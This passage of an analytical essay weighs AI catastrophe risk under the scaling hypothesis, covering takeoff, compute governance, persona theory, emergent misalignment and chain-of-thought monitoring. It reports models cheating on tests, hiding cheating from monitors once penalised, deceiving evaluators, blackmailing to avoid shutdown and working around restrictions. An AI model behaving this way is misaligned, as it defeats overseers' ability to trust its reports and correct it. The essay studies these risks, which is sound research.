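These figures support the idea that takeoff is slower if AI needs more compute, but even with the higher requirement, there is a 50% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years. A fast takeoff doesn't require a sudden jump. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it rises 10,000-fold in slightly under four years. At 100-fold growth a year, which Davidson thought possible once AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, the same increase takes two years. He also thought that superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year unless people chose to slow down.

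The least certain number is the 10,000-fold gap in compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If an AI needed a similar increase in size to close the gap, then under the Chinchilla scaling rule it would also need three times as much data, and so only about ten times as much compute, which is roughly a year's growth at the recent rate. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it could reach 20% long before it mastered the hardest ones. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40%.

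### Compute as a bottleneck on automated research

If AI could discover better algorithms quickly enough, a limited supply of hardware would no longer slow progress much. But researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is

pace of research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

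where labour is the amount of research work, by people or AI, and all three quantities start at 1. If ρ is 1, either input can fully replace the other. At 0, the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute. Below 0, whichever input is scarce increasingly holds back the other. Davidson used −0.5, based on the economic settings he thought most similar to AI research. If compute for experiments stays fixed, more labour then has these effects:

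| Increase in research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10-fold | 3.2 times faster | 2.3 times faster |
| 100-fold | 10 times faster | 3.3 times faster |
| Unlimited | No limit | At most 4 times faster |

With Davidson's value, even 100 million AI researchers could only quadruple the pace until they got more compute. That limit would slow takeoff considerably, but the evidence for it is weak. The value comes from other parts of the economy, where nobody has ever added so many workers at once, and the equal weights are only illustrative.

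Human work can be a bottleneck too. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considers the case where work other than coding strictly limits research. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding can only double their output. AI can raise output further only if it also speeds up choosing experiments and interpreting results.

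### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that this estimate rests largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration in capabilities were closer to 1.3 or 3.

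METR got a lower figure of 1.4 when it included other companies' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

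METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but it did not find that AI could replace Anthropic's researchers. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

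Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. If larger training runs and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Training compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their previous contribution. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

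Cotra then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, which corresponds to ρ = 0. Under that assumption, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

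These numbers fit both Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which leads to superintelligence within a year, and a much less explosive future. If ρ is −0.5, a 12-fold increase in labour speeds up algorithmic progress about 2.4-fold, which is close to the 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up that Cotra's reasoning requires. Adding more labour could raise this to fourfold at most. Anthropic's overall pace would then level off at 2.5 to 3 times its old rate unless it also got more compute for experiments. The current speed-up therefore cannot show whether the next one will be larger or smaller.

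Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably has been using more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of progress. Doubling labour alone would make progress only 1.46 times as fast, so labour accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli similarly concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration, rather than METR's 80%.

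This is compatible with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Tadepalli means the compute that researchers use for experiments. The argument's weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from the company's incentives. If the company bought the chips because of AI's help, how much of the result to credit to AI is also partly a matter of definition. The distinction matters for safety because a regulator can limit chips much more easily than ideas.

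Outsiders have little data to settle this. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. According to Bot Mutiny, midway through the study the company also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight, particularly since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, the published evidence suggests that AI has weakened the link between compute and the pace of progress, and is too limited to show that AI has broken it.

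### Compute governance

As long as advanced AI requires large amounts of computing power, governments can influence its development by regulating chips and data centres, an approach known as compute governance. Anyone can copy an algorithm in secret, but a large data centre is harder to hide because it needs land, a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. The chips come from a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, and a few suppliers could slow down every developer at once.

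One way to regulate AI is to apply extra rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Such a threshold is easy to state, but models below it will become more capable as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, roughly the rate Crox found, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. The threshold will still apply to leading companies if they keep training larger models, but it will eventually miss imitators whose models have today's dangerous abilities.

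Automated research creates a different gap, because a company can run thousands of experiments that each stay below the threshold and use them to design a much better model. For this reason, Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute. To enforce them, regulators would need to know how a company uses its data centres as well as how large they are. Companies could report this information confidentially to auditors or government officials to keep it from competitors. The check that Anthropic dropped shows why regulators could not rely on voluntary access.

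A limit on training runs alone can also create an overhang, since companies may keep buying chips and use them all when the limit ends. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict the supply of chips as well, or lift the limit in stages. Someone who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it but still needs a lot of hardware to run millions of copies. Compute governance is therefore most useful for slowing the first developers of a dangerous ability and limiting how widely others can use it, but it cannot keep the ability scarce for decades.

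### The costs of concentration

Having few developers is safer if each one adds an independent risk. Suppose each developer of AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With three developers the combined risk is about 14%, and with 20 it is about 64%. But the risks are not independent if the three are racing one another. If the race leads each to cut corners and doubles its risk to 10%, the combined risk rises to about 27%. That is still far below 64%, but the race has removed about a quarter of the benefit of having few developers.

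The need for compute can encourage a race. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and trains an even better model, so a competitor that falls a year behind may never catch up. Three companies can negotiate an agreement more easily than 20 can, but each of the three also has more to gain by breaking it.

Compute would also give its owners unusual power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users can. The owner of Davidson's 100 million AGI copies would have a larger workforce than most countries and would not need to persuade them to obey. A company's leaders, or a government that took over its data centres, could use such a workforce to seize control permanently. They could do this with perfectly aligned AI, so progress in alignment would not remove the danger and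 might make the AI more reliable for them. Someone who counts a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe should therefore be less reassured by the cost of compute than someone who counts only human extinction.

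## Language models that resemble humans

If AGI comes from scaling, it will probably grow out of a language model that was first trained to predict human writing. Some researchers think this origin would make it less likely to turn against people. If they are right, people who accept the scaling hypothesis have a reason to lower their estimates of catastrophe.

The argument is that pretraining gives a model knowledge of human values, gives it human-like characters to imitate, and makes it reason in language that people can read. Each would help in a different way, and a model could have any one without the others.

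### What each kind of resemblance would do

Knowledge of human values makes a model safer to instruct. A model trained on a large part of the internet can infer that someone who asks for a quieter street does not want the neighbours killed. Developers can then state a goal in ordinary words instead of writing a formula that covers every case.

But a model can know what people value without acting on it. Fraudsters usually understand honesty very well, and Cotra's Alex needed a detailed knowledge of its evaluators in order to deceive them. Suppose an AI does harm either because it misunderstands what people want or because it understands and does something else anyway:

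chance of harm = m + (1 − m) × d

where *m* is the chance of a misunderstanding and *d* is the chance that a model which understands still acts against people's wishes. If pretraining cuts *m* from 20% to 1% and *d* stays at 5% (invented numbers), the chance of harm falls from 24% to about 6%. Even perfect understanding would leave it at 5%. It could also make the remaining harm worse, because a model that understands people well can deceive them more skilfully.

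A human-like character could lower *d*. A model that imitates a decent person may refuse to hurt people for much the same reasons a decent person would. This depends on which character the model imitates, since human writing also includes many tyrants and liars, and on whether the character stays decent with far more power than any human has had.

If a model has to write its plans down, readable reasoning gives developers a chance to notice a bad plan before the model carries it out, though it does not improve the model's aims.

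### Leike's comparison with game-playing agents

Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, published an early version of the argument in December 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces the start of it. A few years earlier, the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be reinforcement learning from scratch in a wide range of games. An agent trained this way would learn to maximise a simple score, such as survival or wins, but would learn little about human values. Developers would have had to write a goal that captured those values and teach the agent enough about society to understand that goal. A language model learns much about human values and society during pretraining. Leike also thought a pretrained model had no strong goals of its own, so developers could shape its behaviour with fairly little data.

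Leike's evidence included InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained on human feedback. People preferred the answers of a version about the size of GPT-2 to those of the original GPT-3, which was far larger. Apparently, pretraining had supplied most of the ability to follow instructions, and a little more training drew it out. This is good evidence that language models are easy to steer in everyday use. It is weaker evidence about *d*, because people can prefer a model's answers without knowing why the model gives them.

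The comparison can lower someone's estimate only if they would otherwise have expected AI to resemble the game-playing agent. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players that never saw a human game, and nobody would expect such systems to have picked up human scruples. Leike's point should considerably reassure someone who expected that kind of AI.

### Agents built out of language models

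A language model by itself only produces text. In 2023 developers began to build agents around such models, using ordinary software to store the model's notes, prompt it for a plan and carry out the steps. That year the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that AGI built this way would be much easier to align.

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each have a written backstory and a growing file of memories. A program selects the important memories and gives them to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day talking to voters. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Anyone can find out what Sam is trying to do by reading his file.

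Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with several agents that failed under ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. A language agent could read the instruction "put the red bricks on the blue ones", and it would know that keys are only useful for opening chests.

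To estimate the effect on risk, they start from figures by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split a catastrophe from misaligned AGI into steps. They then reduce three of the steps, in one version by a lot and in another more modestly:

| Step, assuming AGI and all earlier steps | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
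| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All steps together** | **10%** | **0.05%** | **1.9%** |

The estimates of 0.05% and 1.9% are meant to include the chance that developers build AGI that isn't a language agent, which makes the lower one hard to believe. If any other kind of AGI carries Carlsmith's 10% risk, an overall estimate of 0.05% requires at least 99.5% confidence that AGI will be a language agent, and an estimate of 1.9% requires at least 81%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to become the main form of AGI because they would be more capable, easier to use and easier to explain, but conceded that developers would have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning instead if it worked better.

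"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" considers the danger that the language model inside an agent might have its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans. The paper argues that nobody tells the model it is steering an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and would not know how to. That was a fair description of the agents in the simulated town of Smallville, but it does not describe current agents. Developers now train the model itself to act as an agent, and it can learn a lot about its role in the process, as Mythos Preview's notes to an imaginary reviewer suggest.

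A reader of the paper's forum version raised a related worry. Paul Christiano took possible attacks on the underlying model seriously when he worked on a similar scheme, and his remedies were burdensome. The reader found no comparable discussion of language agents.

### Christiano's case and the dispute of 2023

Christiano argued in the same year that language model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He was then incubating the evaluation team that became METR, and he wanted it to publish more of what it knew about such agents, even if this sped up their development.

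Christiano thought the main danger of a takeover came from training ever larger networks end to end, which means rewarding a whole system for its final result and letting training determine the intermediate steps. In an agent made of many small steps, the model instead does roughly what a person would approve of at each step, given the goal, so nobody needs to specify a measurable target that the system could learn to game. If the software around the model contributes more of the ability, developers can also reach a given level of capability with a smaller model, which Christiano considered less likely to be deceptive. He wrote that such agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

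Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with much of Christiano's case for sharing information but thought Christiano was wrong about what future agents would look like. Auto-GPT, the best-known attempt to divide a task among many calls to a model, did not really work. Habryka expected companies to train models end to end in complicated, game-like environments until the models could plan over long periods on their own. The resulting system would still contain a language model, but people could no longer follow the system's steps. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways AI could develop.

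Christiano replied that he expected the gap to widen between what a model can do when it answers immediately and what it can do with a chain of thought or with tools. He expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to performance, probably smaller than training on human feedback had made. He predicted that models trained end to end would still reason in steps that were at least superficially understandable and use tools through human interfaces.

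Another critic asked why anyone should add reinforcement learning if readable reasoning could make AI superhuman. Christiano answered that an AI without it would probably not be competitive. He preferred what he called process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer scores each action on whether it looks sensible, before anyone sees the results. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a successful trick that the overseer would have objected to. Christiano thought this was about as safe as imitation, but said it might still be less competitive than training on results.

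### How developers have trained models since 2024

The dispute remained hypothetical until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, people had been prompting models to write out their reasoning since early 2022, but extensive training to improve that reasoning began only with o1-preview. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon followed.

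Habryka was right about the training. Reinforcement learning on results has made far more than a marginal difference, as o3's lead over GPT-4o suggests. Serious reward hacking also appeared long before models could do most of the work of a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was notorious for cheating on tests of its code.

Christiano was right about the form that models' reasoning takes. The gap between quick answers and long chains of thought has grown, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Models trained to get results still reason mostly in words, and they use web browsers and command lines built for people.

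Habryka's point matters more for safety. Christiano's argument depended on the model getting its aims from imitating steps that people approve of, but much of current training rewards whatever gets the task done. His argument still offers a way to monitor the model, which is useful but weaker than a reason to trust it.

### The persona selection model

Human-likeness could survive this change if reinforcement learning mostly adjusts a character that the model learned in pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argues that this is roughly what happens. To predict a story about two colleagues competing for a promotion, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. After training on enough text, it can simulate a vast range of such characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant,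 the character users talk to.

Some of the evidence is behaviour that nobody would have trained on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a cliché of AI takeover stories that Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have produced.

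Other evidence comes from models' internal activity, where researchers have found a direction that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists before any assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Researchers have also found patterns that are active when a model reads about flattery or secrecy. When they strengthen these patterns, the Assistant flatters or conceals things.

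If this picture is complete, it is good news for safety. A dangerous AI would be driven by something like ambition, paranoia or resentment, and developers would have many human examples to help them recognise the signs. They could also supply better role models in the training text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text produced a better-behaved assistant, and adding descriptions of malign AI produced a worse-behaved one.

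### Predicting humans without resembling them

The oldest objection is that a system can predict people without being like them. A detective can anticipate a murderer's next move, and a novelist can write convincing dialogue for a saint. A model that predicts millions of different writers cannot share all their values, and may not share any. Critics often draw such a model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, with a smiling mask. In this view, the Assistant is only a character the model plays, and the model could stop playing it at any time.

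Marks and colleagues take the objection seriously but also describe the opposite view, in which the network resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They lean away from the shoggoth view because, outside the chat format, assistant models mostly continue text as a pretrained model would and show no sign of a separate agenda. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

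Some results do not fit a pure simulator either. In one experiment, the text promised an enjoyable task if a coin landed heads and a repugnant one if it landed tails, and left Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill in the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though the line belonged to the person flipping the coin, not the Assistant. The pretrained version showed no such preference across many variants of the test. Later training had therefore created preferences that affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. It is reassuring that these matched the Assistant's preferences, but a pure simulator would not have had them.

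A model could also deceive people without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a developer who searched the model for signs of a dishonest character would find none.

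The internal evidence is also biased, because researchers can most easily interpret the patterns that a model kept from pretraining. If later training adds mechanisms that are harder to interpret, researchers will tend to miss them and overestimate how human-like the model is. One study found features that exist only after assistant training, but they made up less than 1% of the total.

This evidence supports the view that current assistants' behavior is best described, for now, as that of human-like characters. It is weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

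### Emergent misalignment

Some evidence about characters comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, including some that expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

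Betley's group also ran two controls, one with examples of secure code and one with code as insecure as in the main experiment, but which the user had requested for an educational purpose. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control produced the effect, which was strongest in GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The second control matters most because it shows that the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change.

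The persona account explains this quite well. Training asks, in effect, what sort of character would give this answer, and moves the Assistant towards that character. Suppose that a model begins with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, that a malicious character would slip in a security hole half the time, and that a helpful one would do so 1% of the time. After a single example,

odds of malice = (1 ÷ 99) × (50% ÷ 1%) ≈ 0.5

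which is a probability of about 34%. A second example raises it to 96%. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it, the fraction is 1, and the probability stays at 1%. Real training is much less tidy than this, as the 20% figure shows. But the same reasoning explains why Anthropic's researchers could prevent wider misconduct by telling a model that cheating was acceptable during training.

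Optimists and pessimists both cite the result, and both have a point. Pessimists take it to show that a model's good character is fragile. A few thousand training examples that never mention hostility can turn a helpful assistant hostile, and a company might do this by accident if its training tasks reward cheating. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that making an equally capable evil version of Claude "would be pretty easy".

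To an optimist, the result shows that models learn human concepts of good and bad and apply them broadly. If training on bad code makes a model behave worse in general, training on good conduct should improve its behaviour just as broadly, and developers would not have to cover every situation separately. Researchers who later examined GPT-4o found an internal pattern that strongly controlled the effect, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was probably easier to find than an alien goal would have been.

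The experiment therefore shows that training on narrow tasks changes a model's general character. Whether it changes for better or worse depends on what developers reward. People who trust companies to keep their training tasks clean can lower their estimate of catastrophe because of this result, but the tasks Anthropic had to flag in April 2026 may weaken that trust.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

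If a model's character is uncertain, it helps to be able to read its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought shows what actually produced its answer. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in settings with an easy way to cheat. The models learned to cheat almost always, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

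Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI got a more encouraging result in the same year. They used GPT-4o to watch a stronger reasoning model that was cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning. But when the researchers penalised the reasoning model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

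These findings are compatible if models write down mainly what they need to write down. Taking a hint requires almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint. Planning how to fool a complicated set of tests takes many steps, and language models struggle to work through many steps without writing them down, because they can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each token. A takeover would presumably need a lot of planning, so the OpenAI result is more relevant. It is less clear how long it will stay relevant. Habryka points out that models already answer most hard questions correctly with no written reasoning, and they can do more without it as they improve.

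Reinforcement learning could also change the language a model reasons in. Rewarding a model only for correct answers does nothing to keep its reasoning readable. DeepSeek saw this with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. The model's reasoning switched between languages and was hard to follow. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the model slightly less capable. DeepSeek accepted this small loss, but a company in a close race might not accept a larger one.

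In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not materially reduced a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Still, individual models can be erratic. Marks and colleagues describe how Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. They think their persona account predicts readable reasoning only if the model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking, and they do not know whether it does. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally trained on chains of thought, which shows that a company can weaken this safeguard even when it wants to protect it.

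Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had considered such evidence in 2023, when a study found that GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rationalised biased answers without mentioning the bias. They tried the same on GPT-4, got no biased answers, and concluded that the problem might disappear with better models. Chen's results suggest they were too hopeful.

### Behaviour after a year of heavy reinforcement learning

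Leike has changed his mind about this question twice. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls being worried by the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on tests, o1 often deceived people in evaluations, o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he says "didn't age well".

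Models released later in 2025 did better. Anthropic tests alignment by having one AI put the model into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, while another AI judges what it does. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing.

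Leike's team checked whether the models were behaving well only because they had learned to recognise the tests. They found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated. When they removed it, the model became less aware of the tests and also behaved better. If its good behaviour had been only for show, we would expect it to have behaved worse. This is useful evidence, though it comes from one model and a test judged by an AI.

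Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a darker picture of similar models. It argues that they pursue the appearance of success at a task, driven by a jumble of habits that did well in training rather than by a coherent plan, and it blames most of this on poor reinforcement learning. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed later in 2026, in which models worked around restrictions to finish a job, fit this description better than they fit a near-zero misalignment score. Both accounts can be right, since a model that has stopped blackmailing people in tests may still exaggerate what it has achieved, as many human employees do. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that more capable models are also better aligned, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

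Leike does not think the result extends to superintelligence. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they cannot, developers would be improving a score they can neither inspect nor fully trust. He hopes to avoid that problem by building an AI researcher about as good as a human one, checking its work while people still can, and letting it work out how to align its successors.

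### Which kind of training developers scale

The case that AI resembles humans is strongest for models whose abilities come mostly from pretraining. More pretraining teaches a model more about people and gives it better characters to imitate, and nothing in it rewards the model for deceiving anyone. Reinforcement learning after pretraining keeps this knowledge but can change the character and make the model's reasoning harder to read. Marks and colleagues expect that massively scaling up this later training would give models more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to any human-like character. They add that their account did not become noticeably less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

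Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe given AGI is 20% for a system with no human-likeness. Human-likeness cuts this by half, to 10%, if pretraining supplies most of the system's ability, and by a tenth, to 18%, if reinforcement learning does. Someone who thinks pretraining has a 70% chance of supplying most of the ability should estimate the risk at 12.4%, and someone who puts that chance at 30% should estimate it at 15.6%. Both accept the scaling hypothesis, and they differ only about which part of training spending will grow.

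The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is mildly good news in this respect. A model that learns more from prediction may need less reinforcement learning to reach the same level, and so may stay closer to the characters it learned from people. However, developers are more likely to use the better starting point to build more capable models. Copying human work is unlikely to make a model much better than the best of that work, so to go well beyond human ability, developers have to reward results that no person has achieved. They might do this in settings such as genomic data or networks of industrial sensors, where human characters are little guide. The protection that comes from resembling humans is therefore likely to be greatest in systems at or below human level, which are also the least able to cause a catastrophe.

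## What people expect if scaling is not enough

As with opacity and human-likeness, every effect of the scaling hypothesis on a person's estimate of catastrophe depends on what they would believe without it. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that AGI built by scaling would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both used to think scaling would fail, but Ana expected its replacement to carry a 5% risk and Ben expected 60%. If both now accept the scaling hypothesis, Ana's estimate of the risk given AGI rises from 5% to 15%, and Ben's falls from 60% to 15%.

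### AGI as distant or manageable

Many people who reject scaling conclude that there is little to worry about. They argue, according to *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), that language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is too far off to matter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that today's methods are insufficient, and expects AGI to combine ideas from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) with something else. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) traces the claim that deep learning had hit a wall to an essay Marcus published in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. People repeated the claim in late 2024, just before reinforcement learning produced large gains. This poor record is a reason to distrust confident statements about where language models will stop improving, though it doesn't show that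 the models will reach AGI.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. He is confident about safety mainly because he believes engineers can control such a system by giving it explicit objectives, including some that act as guardrails. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that LeCun's proposed design has an unsolved alignment problem, since somebody still has to find objectives that produce good behaviour in a very capable planner.

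The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor care less about which algorithm succeeds. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects will spread over decades because organisations adapt slowly. They think people can manage the risks by ordinary means, such as monitoring and more resilient institutions. Someone could accept the scaling law in full and still hold this view. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mostly about speed with forecasters who point to 2027. Better language models alone should therefore change their estimate less than LeCun's.

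### Byrnes's more dangerous successor

Byrnes also rejects scaling, and is much more worried than most people who accept it. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that a small group could take AI from unimpressive to superintelligent with little warning ("foom" is slang for such a takeoff). Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance picture a smooth path from language models to superintelligence, and explains the disagreement in one line: "They expect LLMs to scale to ASI, and I don't." (LLMs are large language models, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

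Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI could found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. People can do this, but Byrnes thinks language models never will. Byrnes infers from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes describes it as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets. An AI that had this core could teach itself industrial design, as a person can, without anyone adapting it to the job.

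The next step concerns compute. Byrnes guesses that training such an AI from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s, the data-centre chips that Byrnes expects researchers to use, can perform roughly 10^16 calculations per second together, so training would take

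2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^16 = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days.

Byrnes guesses that the training run would need one five-hundredth of the computation in the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Tens of thousands of groups could afford a run of that size. His guess rests on his own views about what the brain computes, and it is lower than Cotra's figure of about 10^24 calculations for the first 32 years of a human life.

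Byrnes then argues that progress would be sudden because the system would not begin by copying people. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, but imitation gives them no obvious way to go far beyond it. Byrnes compares the new algorithm to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It started with no skill, but once it could match a skilled human, it needed little more work to become strongly superhuman. By the time a brain-like AI could do anything that language models cannot, the hard research would already be done. Byrnes puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. The change would take at most about two years, and possibly only a single training run. Developers might never release a weak version, so nobody could learn from its mistakes.

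Finally, the system would lack the human-like characters that language models pick up from text. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that, without a conceptual breakthrough, it would scheme against people and not care whether they lived. One objection is that brains run on this kind of algorithm and most people are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes human kindness to social instincts, which work as built-in rewards. The AI would not acquire such instincts merely by reading about them, but he is trying to find out how they work so that developers could build something similar, which offers some hope.

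Byrnes expected superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between about 2030 and 2050. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes put the probability of doom at 90% and admitted some surprise at how much language models could do. Byrnes still thought the models struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data and could not wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves.

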